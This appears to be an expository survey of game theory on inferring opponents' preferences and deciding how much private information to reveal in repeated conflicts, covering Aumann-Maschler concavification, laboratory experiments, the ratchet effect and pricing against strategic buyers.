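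In equilibrium, the opponent blocks the first item three quarters of the time. The agent then expects $3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75$ from requesting the first item and $1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.75$ from requesting the second. If the opponent blocked the first item less often, the agent would always request it, and the opponent would want to block it every time. If the opponent blocked it more often, the agent would never request it, and the opponent would gain nothing by blocking it.

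An observer can infer from this pattern in the opponent's behaviour that the first item is worth three times as much to the agent as the second. The agent's own requests reveal what the *opponent* stands to lose, because the agent has to request each item just often enough to keep the opponent indifferent.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, solved this problem for a broad range of games. They start with the probability $p$ of each combination of actions and assume that no player could gain by replacing one action with another. For each player $i$, action $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$, this means that

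$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \ge 0$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. The unknown utilities $u_i$ appear only in sums, multiplied by known probabilities, so a computer can find values that satisfy all the conditions by linear programming. This stays fast with many players if a few numbers describe each player's utility and the observer knows how the players affect one another, such as which drivers share which roads. If the observer also has to work out that structure, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

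Many different utilities usually satisfy the conditions. Utilities of zero always do, since a player who cares about nothing has no reason to change anything. The conditions also still hold if all of a player's utilities are multiplied by 10, so an observer of the blocking game can learn that the items' values are in a ratio of 3 to 1, but not whether they are 3 and 1 or 30 and 10. Kuleshov and Schrijvers rule out the zero solution by requiring the numbers that describe a player's utility to add up to 1. The observer still needs a principle for choosing among the remaining solutions, such as preferring simple ones.

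### Inferring values from bids

Equilibrium often poorly describes players who are still learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that bids in frequent online advertising auctions move in cycles and appear to come from algorithms.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore made a weaker assumption. They assumed that, over the whole period, a bidder does almost as well as it would have done with the best single bid, chosen in hindsight. The shortfall is the bidder's regret, $\varepsilon$. Suppose that switching to a fixed bid $b'$ would have changed the bidder's clicks by $\Delta P(b')$ and its costs by $\Delta C(b')$. Its value per click, $v$, must then satisfy

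$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'$$

For example, suppose an advertiser paid 100 for 100 clicks. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for 150, and a lower one 80 clicks for 70. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most the extra 50 they would have cost, so a click is worth at most 2.5. The 20 clicks it would have lost with the lower bid were worth at least the 30 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least 1.5. If the advertiser may have a regret of up to 10, the range widens to between 1 and 3.

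Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of bids from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For each advertisement, they picked the value that implied the least regret relative to the best fixed bid. Bids averaged about 60% of these values. An auctioneer that trusts such an estimate knows roughly how far it can raise its minimum price, at least until bidders start distorting their bids to mislead it. But only about 30% of the advertisements were consistent with almost no regret, and many of the others implied substantial regret.

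Nekipelov and colleagues couldn't check their estimates because they didn't know the advertisers' true values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the regret method on participants whose values the experimenters had assigned. The 120 participants bid in groups of five for 25 minutes, with one auction every second, and never settled into an equilibrium. With payment rules like those of search engines, the regret method had a typical error of about 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference between 26% and 31% was statistically significant. In auctions where bidding one's true value was the best policy, the regret method was about as accurate as taking each participant's average bid.

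The errors were largest for participants with low values. They kept overbidding, perhaps because sensible bids left them in the worst positions. Those with the lowest value earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have brought them. Because the method assumes that bidders have little regret, it inferred high values from their high bids. Under the search-engine rules, its estimates for the lowest-value participants averaged 137% of the true value. A seller who based prices on these estimates would price such buyers out.

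### Separating preferences from beliefs

An observer may be unable to tell from a player's actions what they want, even if the player never makes mistakes, because actions depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a poker player holds four tens, and only one possible hand can beat her. Her last remaining opponent raises, so she must call or fold. She calls if she wants to win money and thinks he is bluffing. She also calls if she thinks he has the winning hand and wants to lose to him, hoping that winning will make him more receptive to her advances later. Her call rules out some combinations of belief and goal, but it doesn't show whether she wants the money. Asking her may not help, since she has reasons to lie about both her beliefs and her goal.

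The same ambiguity arises in bargaining. A buyer who rejects a price of 8 may value the good at 6, or may value it at 10 and expect the price to fall. The seller can tell these two cases apart only if it knows something about what the buyer expects.

An opponent that controls the buyer's information has an advantage in inferring the buyer's preferences. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study a platform that privately recommends an action to each user, such as a route or a price, and then sees what each user does. The platform announces in advance how likely it is to make each combination of recommendations. Users can work out from these probabilities and their own recommendation what the others have probably been told, so the platform knows what they believe.

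Even then, the platform may be unable to identify a user's preferences. Alanqary and colleagues give an example with two possible users, here called Eva and Finn. Each chooses among four actions, and the payoff also depends on whether another player chooses left or right.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, if the other goes left | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Eva, if the other goes right | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
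| Finn, if the other goes left | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Finn, if the other goes right | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

If Eva and Finn always choose their best action, they behave identically. Each takes action 1 when the probability of left is below 1/3, action 2 up to 1/2, action 3 up to 3/5, and action 4 above that. No recommendation can distinguish them, although their preferences differ. For example, when the probability of left is 0.43, both choose action 2, but Eva prefers action 3 to action 1, while Finn prefers the reverse.

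Less rational users reveal more about their preferences. Suppose they sometimes switch from the recommended action to any better one, even if it isn't the best. If the platform recommends action 1 at a probability of 0.43, Eva will sometimes switch to action 3, but Finn never will. Alanqary and colleagues proved that the platform can learn such users' preferences as precisely as it likes, apart from differences that never affect their choices. The proof excludes some special cases, such as games in which one action is never better than another. The platform may need more observations as users come closer to always choosing the best action, and the bound on that number grows exponentially.

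The platform can make recommendations that people will follow without identifying their preferences. Alanqary and colleagues also designed a procedure that gives users little reason to deviate over time, whether they are perfectly or imperfectly rational. An opponent that only wants to predict Eva's choices among these four actions can therefore treat her as Finn. The difference between them matters if the available actions change. Without action 2, Eva would switch from action 1 to action 3 at a probability of 0.41, and Finn at 0.45.

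### Paying to learn a rival's preferences

Inference takes effort, so an opponent has to decide whether it is worthwhile. Gauer and Kuzmics (2017), in *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations*, analyse games in which each player can secretly incur a small cost to learn the other's preferences. They focus on conflict games, where the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions, whatever their preferences turn out to be. They prove that when the cost is small enough, each player in equilibrium chooses to learn the other's preferences with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and that this probability approaches neither 0 nor 1 as the cost approaches zero.

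The blocking game shows why. Suppose the agent is equally likely to value the items at 3 and 1 or at 1 and 3. The opponent loses 3 if the agent gets one item and 1 if the agent gets the other, with each item equally likely to cause the larger loss. Neither player knows the other's numbers without paying.

If both players always paid, they would both know which game they were in and would play its equilibrium. Each would then be indifferent between its two actions, so it could save the cost and choose at random. If neither ever paid, the agent would request its favourite item, and the opponent would gain by finding out which item that was.

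In this example, the bounds that Gauer and Kuzmics derived put the probability that the opponent pays between 1/2 and 3/4 as the cost approaches zero. For instance, the opponent could pay half the time, block the agent's favourite item whenever it knows which one that is, and otherwise block either item at random. It would then block the favourite three quarters of the time, the same as if it always knew the agent's preferences.

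The agent is therefore no better off than if the opponent always knew. If neither player could learn anything, the agent would request its favourite item and get it half the time, for an average of 1.5. When learning takes almost no effort, the average falls to 0.75. The opponent's average loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the agent can learn which item the opponent most wants to protect. Both players would do better if learning were impossible.

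Outside conflict games, players may always pay to learn their opponent's preferences. Gauer and Kuzmics describe a game with two actions, in which each player is equally likely to insist on the first action, insist on the second, or want to match the other player. Players who want to match gain 1 if they succeed. Without information, they fail whenever they guess wrong about an opponent who insists on one of the actions. Each player expects this to happen to them with probability at least 1/9, so both always pay to learn if it costs less than 1/9.

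## How much private information to use in a repeated conflict

An agent could keep its actions from revealing its preferences by acting as if it didn't know them, but then it would gain nothing from knowing them. In a single round where both sides move at once, it has no reason to do this. If it faces the same opponent repeatedly, acting on its preferences in one round can reveal them and help the opponent in every later round.

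Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this trade-off between 1966 and 1968 in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which they later published as a book. For zero-sum games, they worked out how much of its information a player should use in the long run. This can be all of it, none of it or a specific part, depending on the payoffs.

### The model and the theorem

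Chance picks one of two states, $a$ with probability $p$ or $b$ with probability $1-p$. The state might be which of two items the agent's principal wants. Only the agent learns the state, so it is the informed player. Each state has its own payoff table, $G^a$ or $G^b$, and the two sides play the chosen state's table in every round, choosing their actions simultaneously. After each round both see the actions, but the opponent doesn't see the payoffs. If it did, it could quickly work out the state, as Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*. The agent tries to maximize its average payoff over many rounds, and the opponent tries to minimize it.

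In concealing play, the agent ignores its information and acts the same way in both states. Each pair of actions is then worth its average over the two states, so the two sides are in effect playing the table $pG^a + (1-p)G^b$. Let $u(p)$ be the value of that game, which is the most the agent can guarantee itself on average per round.

The concavification of $u$, written $\operatorname{Cav} u$, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. On a graph, it is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve. It follows $u$ where the curve bulges upwards, and it crosses any dip in a straight line.

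Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the repeated game approaches $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$ as the number of rounds grows. Renault, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives bounds for a game of $T$ rounds, whose value per round is $v_T(p)$:

$$\operatorname{Cav} u(p) \le v_T(p) \le \operatorname{Cav} u(p) + \frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute payoff in either table. If the states are equally likely and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the agent can get at most 0.1 more per round than $\operatorname{Cav} u$ in a 100-round game. The value per round never rises as the game gets longer.

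### Using none, all or part of the information

The earlier game, in which an agent requests one of two items while an opponent blocks one, is a classic example. The principal is equally likely to want either item, and the agent scores 1 if it gets the item the principal wants and 0 otherwise.

In a single round, the agent averages 1/2 by requesting the item the principal wants, as before. If it keeps doing this, the opponent learns from the first request which item to block, and the agent gets nothing from the second round on. Its average over $T$ rounds is $1/(2T)$, which tends to 0.

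If the agent instead requests an item at random in every round, the opponent learns nothing. The agent asks for the right item half the time, and the opponent fails to block it half of those times, so the agent gets 1/4 per round throughout the game. For a general $p$, concealing play yields $u(p) = p(1-p)$. This curve is concave, so $\operatorname{Cav} u$ equals $u$, and the agent can do no better in the long run.

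In a short game, an agent can do slightly better by concealing its information until the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) calculated the exact values for games of up to five rounds in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*. With payoffs of 1, the values per round are 0.5, 0.375, 0.333, 0.321 and 0.307. Waiting until the last round is optimal in games of up to three rounds, but in longer games the agent gains a tiny amount by revealing some information earlier.

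An agent with no information about what the principal wants would still earn 0.25 per round by playing the concealing strategy. Knowing what the principal wants therefore adds 0.25 to the agent's payoff in a one-round game, but only about 0.29 in total over five rounds. If asking the principal lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, the agent shouldn't ask in either game, even though it could use the answer five times in the longer one.

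In contrast, the agent should use its information fully if one of the two items is defective and the agent scores −1 for getting that item and 0 otherwise. An agent that never requests the defective item scores 0 in every round. The opponent soon works out which item is defective, but it can't make the agent request it. An agent that conceals its information gets the defective item a quarter of the time, for an average score of −1/4. In this game $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is 0 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and negative in between, so $\operatorname{Cav} u$ is 0 for every $p$. Using the information is therefore worth 1/4 per round, however long the game lasts.

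In another classic game, the agent should reveal part of what it knows. The principal is again equally likely to want either item, and the agent requests one. At the same time, the opponent either guesses which item the principal wants or passes. The agent gets 0 if the guess is correct and 4 if it is wrong. If the opponent passes, the agent gets 2 for requesting the right item and −2 for requesting the wrong one.

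If the agent always requests the right item, the opponent guesses correctly from the second round on, and the agent gets 0. If the agent conceals its information, the opponent can pass in every round. The agent's request is then right only half the time, so its average is again 0. It can guarantee 1 per round as follows:

1. Before the first round, choose the item the principal wants with probability 3/4 and the other item with probability 1/4.
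2. Request the chosen item in every round.

Suppose the opponent sees the agent requesting item 1. The probability that the principal wants item 1 is then

$$\frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac34}{\frac12 \cdot \frac34 + \frac12 \cdot \frac14} = \frac34$$

If the opponent guesses item 1, it is wrong a quarter of the time, and the agent gets 1 on average. If it guesses item 2, the agent gets 3 on average. If it passes, the agent gets $2 \cdot \frac34 - 2 \cdot \frac14 = 1$ on average. The same is true with the items reversed, so no response gives the agent less than 1 on average. Later requests don't help the opponent, because they only repeat the first.

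The agent must draw at random only once. If it drew again in every round, it would request the right item in about 75 of the first 100 rounds, and the opponent could identify that item by counting requests.

In this game, $u$ has two peaks of height 1, at $p = 1/4$ and $p = 3/4$, and falls to 0 between them at $p = 1/2$. $\operatorname{Cav} u$ equals 1 everywhere between the peaks. The agent's random choice moves the opponent's belief from $1/2$ to either $1/4$ or $3/4$, where concealing play is worth 1 instead of 0.

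### Why the agent can get this much

The first half of the proof generalises that random choice. Whatever the agent does, the opponent's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to its original belief $p$. Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma shows that the agent can produce *any* set of beliefs that meets this condition. To give the opponent the belief $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, the agent sends signal $s$ with probability

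$$\frac{\lambda_s\, p_s}{p} \text{ in state } a, \qquad \frac{\lambda_s (1-p_s)}{1-p} \text{ in state } b$$

In the guessing game, the agent wants beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4, each with probability 1/2. In state $a$, the formula for the first belief gives $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 \div \frac12 = \frac34$, as before.

After the signal, the agent conceals everything else and guarantees itself $u(p_s)$ per round. Averaged over the possible signals, this guarantee is $\sum_s \lambda_s u(p_s)$. With the best choice of beliefs, this average equals $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$. The agent can send the signal through a few early actions, which hardly affect the average payoff of a long game.

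### Why the opponent can stop it getting more

An agent profits from its information by acting differently in different states, which also changes the opponent's belief about the state. In any round, the extra profit is at most $M$ times the total change the opponent should expect in its probabilities for the states.

Beliefs can't keep changing a lot. If $p_t$ is the opponent's probability for state $a$ after $t$ rounds, its expected value next round is always its value now. The expected squares of its changes therefore add up to at most $p(1-p)$ over the whole game, which implies that

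$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,|p_{t+1} - p_t| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

Suppose the opponent always plays its best strategy for the average table at its current belief. In each round, the agent then gets at most $u(p_t)$ plus its profit from acting differently in the two states. The average of $u(p_t)$ can't exceed $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$, and the average extra profit per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives the upper bound in the theorem.

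This defence requires the opponent to know the agent's strategy, since it couldn't update its belief correctly otherwise. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability provides a defence that works without this knowledge. The opponent sets a cap on the agent's average payoff in each state and tries to enforce both caps at once. To choose the caps, it draws a straight line that touches $\operatorname{Cav} u$ at $p$ and never goes below $\operatorname{Cav} u$. The line's height at $p = 1$ is the cap for state $a$, and its height at $p = 0$ is the cap for state $b$. If the opponent enforces both caps, the agent's expected payoff is at most $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$.

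The opponent doesn't know the state, but it sees every action, so it can calculate the average payoff the agent would have earned so far in each state. While both averages are within their caps, the opponent can play anything. Otherwise, it weights each state by how far the average exceeds the cap, with zero weight for a state within its cap, and plays its best strategy for the table averaged with those weights. Because the line is nowhere below $u$, this pulls the averages back towards the caps. The expected excess over the caps is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$.

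In the blocking game with even odds, the line is flat and both caps are 1/4. Suppose that after 20 rounds the agent has received item 1 nine times and item 2 seven times. Its average payoff is 0.45 if the principal wants item 1 and 0.35 if it wants item 2. These exceed the caps by 0.2 and 0.1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The opponent therefore blocks item 1 with probability 2/3, without having to decide which item the principal probably wants. Whichever item the agent requests next, its expected payoff under those weights is 2/9, which is below 1/4.

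### Computing the strategies

The theorem doesn't include a practical way to calculate $\operatorname{Cav} u$ for a large game. Gilpin and Sandholm provided an algorithm that approximates it to any desired accuracy:

1. Choose an evenly spaced grid of beliefs.
2. For each belief on the grid, find $u$ by linear programming, a standard and fast method for maximising a sum under linear constraints.
3. Use one more linear program to find the mixture of grid beliefs that averages out to the true starting belief and has the highest average $u$.

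In the guessing game, a grid of beliefs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/4 gives values of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. For a starting belief of 1/2, the best mixture puts equal weight on 1/4 and 3/4, which is the exact solution. The agent can work out from this mixture how to randomise at the start. The opponent can use Blackwell's method by solving at most one small linear program per round.

Aumann and Maschler found a game in which the optimal probabilities are irrational, so a method like this can sometimes only approximate them. The running time grows moderately with the number of actions but very quickly with the number of states. With increments of 0.01, the second step requires 101 linear programs for two states and about 4.6 million for five. If the agent's type is its ranking of five issues, there are 120 states, and even increments of 0.1 would require more than 200 trillion linear programs.

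### How well people hide what they know

Jacquemet and Koessler tested the theory at the University of Strasbourg with versions of the three games. They multiplied the payoffs of the blocking game by 10 and rescaled those of the guessing game so that nobody could lose points. They also changed the game in which the agent should reveal everything, so that the right action earned the informed player 6 or 4 points and the wrong one earned nothing. An opponent who learned the state could therefore limit the informed player to 4 points.

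Each pair of participants played one type of game 20 times, with four games of each length from one to five rounds. Participants kept the same partner and role throughout, and learned the state and their payoffs at the end of each game. Thirty-three pairs played the blocking game, 12 played the game where revealing everything is best, and 11 played the guessing game. Other pairs played the blocking game with neither side informed. Each participant was paid one euro per point of their average payoff in three randomly chosen games, plus a fixed fee in the two blocking treatments.

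The table shows the informed player's average points per round, with the theoretical value in brackets. Where neither player was informed, the figures are for the player in the same role.

| Game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best to reveal everything | 4.71 (5.00) | 4.65 (4.50) | 4.40 (4.33) | 4.36 (4.25) | 4.21 (4.20) |
| Guessing game | 5.52 (6.00) | 5.22 (4.50) | 4.45 (4.50) | 4.60 (4.50) | 4.75 (4.50) |
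| Blocking game | 4.62 (5.00) | 3.14 (3.75) | 3.53 (3.33) | 3.09 (3.21) | 2.65 (3.07) |
| Blocking game, nobody informed | 2.19 (2.50) | 2.50 (2.50) | 2.85 (2.50) | 2.47 (2.50) | 2.10 (2.50) |

Participants were good at using information when they should. In the game where revealing everything is best, they chose the right action at least 94% of the time in every round. When the guessing game had three or more rounds, they requested the right item between 66% and 89% of the time before the last round, close to the recommended 75%. These frequencies don't show whether they chose an item once and kept to it, as the long-run strategy requires.

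They were much worse at hiding information. In the first round of a two-round blocking game, they should have requested each item half the time, but they requested the right one 89% of the time. They also fell most clearly short on points in that game, scoring 3.14 instead of 3.75. Over the five rounds of the longest game, they requested the right item 58%, 71%, 74%, 85% and 98% of the time. They did hold back more when more rounds remained, which is when revealing the information does the most harm.

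In Jacquemet and Koessler's five-round blocking games, informed players averaged 2.65 points and players without information averaged 2.10, a statistically significant difference. Jacquemet and Koessler had considered that people who couldn't ignore their information might instead end up worse off than people who had none. But a player who always requested the right item would average only 1 point over five rounds against an opponent who fully exploited it. Opponents in the experiment came fairly close to doing so. When an informed player had requested only the right item so far, they held that player to about 1.5 points on average in the next round. A more attentive opponent, such as a program that updates its belief after every move, might punish careless use of information somewhat more heavily.

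### Short-lived opponents and several opponents

Meeting each opponent only once doesn't let an agent use its information more freely if newcomers can see all the earlier actions. Waizmann (2022) shows in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* that the agent still gets $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$ in the long run, a result Waizmann credits to an earlier paper by Beaud and Sorin. Each newcomer only has to respond to the record so far, and the agent adds to that record whenever it uses its information.

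The agent can do better if its opponents must give up points to observe it. In Waizmann's example, the opponent in the blocking game has an extra option that shows everyone the agent's request but gives the agent 2 points. Nobody learns the request unless the opponent chooses this option. An opponent who plays only once never chooses it, because only later opponents would benefit. The agent can therefore request the right item every time and get 1/2 point per round.

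A patient opponent would look occasionally, at random times. Looking once every 100 rounds reduces its payoff by only about 0.02 per round, and it would eventually learn which item the agent keeps requesting, returning the agent's payoff to 1/4.

An agent can do worse when it faces several opponents at once, because a disclosure that helps against one may hurt against another. Pahl (2023), in *Information spillover in multiple zero-sum games*, considers an agent that plays the blocking game against one opponent and the guessing game against another. The state is the same in both games, and each opponent sees the actions in both. If played separately, the games would be worth 1/4 and 1, or 1.25 in total.

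In the guessing game, the agent has to move its opponent's belief to 3/4 or 1/4, but the opponent in the blocking game then has the same belief. Concealing play in the blocking game is then worth only $\frac34 \cdot \frac14 = \frac{3}{16}$, so the total falls to about 1.19, which is the most the agent can guarantee.

The agent can still get the full 1.25 if everyone cooperates. Pahl proves that this is possible in equilibrium whenever each game, taken separately, has an equilibrium in which the agent reveals nothing. In the guessing game's equilibrium of this kind, the opponent guesses item 1 in a quarter of the rounds, item 2 in another quarter and passes in the rest, while the agent requests each item equally often in the rounds where the opponent passes. This gives the agent an average of 1 whichever item the principal wants. Both sides keep to the timetable because play returns to the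 usual strategies if either deviates. The blocking game has a similar timetable. Pahl also gives an example of a pair of games in which the agent loses from this spillover in every equilibrium.

### Conflicts without a single long-run value

When only one player is informed and payoffs are averages, the highest payoff the agent can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. With other payoffs, the two may differ. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, allow payoffs to depend on other long-run features, such as how much an investor's profits fluctuate. They require only that changing a finite number of actions never changes the payoff.

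They prove that the most the agent can guarantee is still $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$, where $u$ is now the value of concealing play under the new payoffs. The agent still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But in one of their examples, the agent can guarantee only 1/4, while an agent that knows the opponent's strategy can always get about 1/2. The opponent has no single strategy that protects it against every strategy of the agent, whereas Blackwell's method provides one when payoffs are averages.

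The same problem can arise with average payoffs if both sides have private information, as they do in most negotiations. Renault describes such a game, in which one player can guarantee itself an average payoff of only −1/4 in the long run, while the other can't guarantee holding that payoff below 0. Every version with a fixed number of rounds has a value, but no pair of strategies secures a common value in all sufficiently long versions.

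### Games with some common interest

In a mixed-motive game, the two sides can do better by agreeing on how to use the agent's information. Renault describes a type of equilibrium called a joint plan. In the first few rounds, the agent sends a message through its actions, using a code both sides know. Both sides then follow the sequence of actions planned for that message. If one side deviates, the other punishes it for the rest of the game.

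The agent must have no reason to send a false message. Suppose a buyer values a good at either 10 or 6 in every round, and the seller has no costs. If the seller charged 8 after a message of "10" and 6 after "6", every buyer would claim the lower value. These prices can work if buyers who claim the lower value can buy only every other round. A buyer with a value of 10 then gains an average of 2 per round from either message, so it has no reason to lie. A buyer with a value of 6 breaks even by telling the truth and would lose 2 per round by claiming 10. If the seller later tries to charge more, the buyer can stop buying.

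Sylvain Sorin proved in 1983 that some joint plan is always an equilibrium when there are two states, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended this to any number of states in 1995. In any equilibrium, the agent's average payoff is at least $\operatorname{Cav} u(p)$, where $u$ is calculated as if the opponent only wanted to hurt the agent. The zero-sum theory therefore gives a minimum payoff for mixed-motive games, but there can be many equilibria above that minimum, and the agent may reveal different amounts of information in each.

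The agent may also have to reveal its information in more than one step. Sergiu Hart showed in 1985 how players who don't discount future payoffs can alternate partial disclosures with joint lotteries. In a simple joint lottery, each side picks one of two actions at random, and they follow one plan if the picks match and another if they don't. Neither side can change the odds by itself. Some of the resulting equilibrium payoffs can't be reached, even approximately, if the number of disclosures has a fixed limit.

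Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, found that this complication disappears when both sides discount the future slightly and at the same rate. The result covers games with two possible types in which the opponent knows its own payoffs and the players can reach a wide enough variety of payoffs. Every equilibrium payoff is then close to one that the players can achieve with a limited number of disclosures. But the set of equilibrium payoffs is typically larger than without discounting, so the agent still has to know which equilibrium its opponent expects before deciding how much to reveal.

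## Learning from an opponent who plans ahead

A seller who deals with the same buyer many times can learn about the buyer's value from the response to each price. An acceptance suggests a high value, and a refusal suggests a low one. But a buyer who expects to come back may refuse a good price now to get lower prices later. The seller then learns little about the buyer's value or draws a false conclusion about it.

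### The ratchet effect

Economists call this behaviour the ratchet effect. People conceal what they could do or pay because they expect that accepting good terms now will bring worse terms later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied the effect in planned economies, where a central planner revises a firm's incentives after seeing how it performed. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished goods to avoid looking too productive.

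Suppose the buyer in the earlier sale, whose value is equally likely to be 10 or 6, needs one unit in each of two periods. The seller names a price each period but can't commit in advance to the second price. Both sides multiply second-period gains by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

If only high-value buyers accept the first price $p$, a purchase reveals that the buyer's value is 10, and the seller charges 10 next time. After a refusal, it charges 6. A high-value buyer who accepts gains $10 - p$ now and nothing later, while one who refuses gains 4 later, which is worth $4\delta$ now. So the buyer accepts only if

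$$p \le 10 - 4\delta$$

The seller can charge up to 8 when $\delta$ is 0.5, but only 6 when $\delta$ is 1. Low-value buyers also accept a price of 6, so the seller learns nothing at that price.

Even when the seller can separate the two kinds of buyer, it doesn't profit from doing so. A first price of $10 - 4\delta$ earns $5 - 2\delta$ on average in the first period. The seller then charges each buyer their full value, which adds $8\delta$, for a total of $5 + 6\delta$. Charging 6 in both periods earns more, $6 + 6\delta$. Knowing the buyer's value is worth an extra $2\delta$ in the second period, but the seller gives up the same amount in the first by lowering the price enough to get high-value buyers to reveal themselves.

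A high-value buyer who ignored the future would accept a first price of 10. With no discounting, the seller would then earn 13 in total, compared with 12 when the buyer plans ahead, and the high-value buyer would gain nothing instead of 8.

With more periods, a buyer has more to lose by revealing their value. In a three-period version, a high-value buyer who buys at a revealing price gives up $4\delta + 4\delta^2$. This exceeds 4 once $\delta$ is above about 0.62, so the first price would have to be below 6 for high-value buyers to accept it. Low-value buyers would accept that price too, so no first price can then fully separate the two.

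Laffont and Tirole proved a stronger result for a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm's cost depends on its efficiency, which can take any value in a range, and on its manager's effort. The regulator sees only the cost. Whatever payments it offers in the first period, there is no equilibrium in which every type of firm reveals its exact efficiency.

To see why, suppose that an effort of $e$ costs the manager $e^2/2$ and that the efficient effort is 1. If the firm reveals its efficiency, the regulator will pay it just enough next time to cover that effort. If it passes for a firm whose costs are naturally 0.1 higher, it can meet next period's target with an effort of only 0.9, which saves the manager 0.095. The firm loses much less from the pretence in the first period, because it was already choosing the cost level that suited it best, and a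 small departure from a best choice causes a loss roughly proportional to the square of the departure. If the pretence is small enough, the later gain therefore exceeds the first-period loss, even if the firm gives the future very little weight.

The regulator would do better if it could promise to ignore what it learns. Laffont and Tirole point out that a regulator with this power would offer the same payments in both periods, and firms would have no reason to hide their efficiency. Such promises are often not credible, for example because a government usually can't bind its successors.

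### A seller who would rather not recognise the buyer

In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1988) study the same problem between a seller and a buyer over many periods. In lecture notes of the same title, Liang compares the seller's profits when high-value buyers are common enough that the high price is the best one-time price. In that case, a seller that rents out a good, recognises returning buyers and can't commit to future prices earns less than one that can't tell buyers apart.

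In the two-period sale, suppose the high value has probability 0.7 and there is no discounting. A seller that can't recognise anyone charges 10 both times and earns 14 on average. A seller that recognises the buyer can't earn as much, because a high-value buyer would refuse 10 at first, hoping to pay 6 next time. It can earn at most 13, by charging 6 first and 10 afterwards. A high-value buyer gains 4 when recognised and nothing otherwise, so the buyer benefits from being recognised.

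A seller can get the buyer to reveal its value by making a partial promise about later prices, but it may not profit from the information. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* considers a 2014 model in which the seller can't raise the price once the buyer has bought. If the two values are again equally likely and there is no discounting, this rule lets the seller charge 8 in the first period. A high-value buyer is willing to accept because it gains 2 in each of the two periods, the same total it would get by waiting for a price of 6. The seller learns the buyer's value but earns only 11 on average, compared with 12 from charging 6 throughout.

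Patience alone doesn't solve the seller's problem. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* analyses a firm and a worker who both care almost as much about the distant future as the present. If productive workers are rare enough, the firm offers a contract that doesn't distinguish them from the others.

### Learning prices by trial and error

So far, the seller has known how likely each value is. But an online advertising exchange may have to learn this while selling thousands of slots a day to the same advertiser. When nobody else bids, the exchange's minimum price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

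Many pricing algorithms aim for low regret, which means earning nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's responses. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, explain why this is a poor goal when the buyer plans ahead. If a buyer who values each slot at 0.5 refuses every price above 0.01, then 0.01 is the best fixed price given those refusals, so the seller can have almost no regret while earning almost no revenue.

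They propose a measure called strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts every price up to their value. Their simplest algorithm, for a buyer whose value never changes, starts at the highest possible price, 1. It multiplies the price by a number slightly below 1 after each refusal and keeps the price the same after each purchase.

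Suppose there are a million rounds and each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. If the buyer discounts each round by a factor of 0.9, all its future purchases count for about as much as ten purchases now. One more refusal therefore saves it only about 1% of the price, so it starts buying when the price is about 1% below its value of 0.5. Amin and colleagues' bound limits the seller's loss to about 1.2% of the 500,000 it could have earned from a truthful buyer.

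The same algorithm fails against a buyer who doesn't discount future gains. That buyer does best by refusing about the first 7,600 offers, which lowers the price to roughly 0.0005, and then buying in every remaining round. The seller earns about 500 instead of 500,000.

A better algorithm could reduce this loss, but none can make it negligible for every buyer. Amin and colleagues define the buyer's horizon as the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. They prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes strategic regret of at least one twelfth of that horizon. Without discounting, the horizon is the number of rounds, so the seller's loss over a million rounds can be 83,000 or more.

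The seller could still learn the buyer's value, for example by choosing every price at random. The buyer would have no reason to lie, since its responses couldn't affect later prices. But the seller couldn't use what it learned without changing how the buyer responds.

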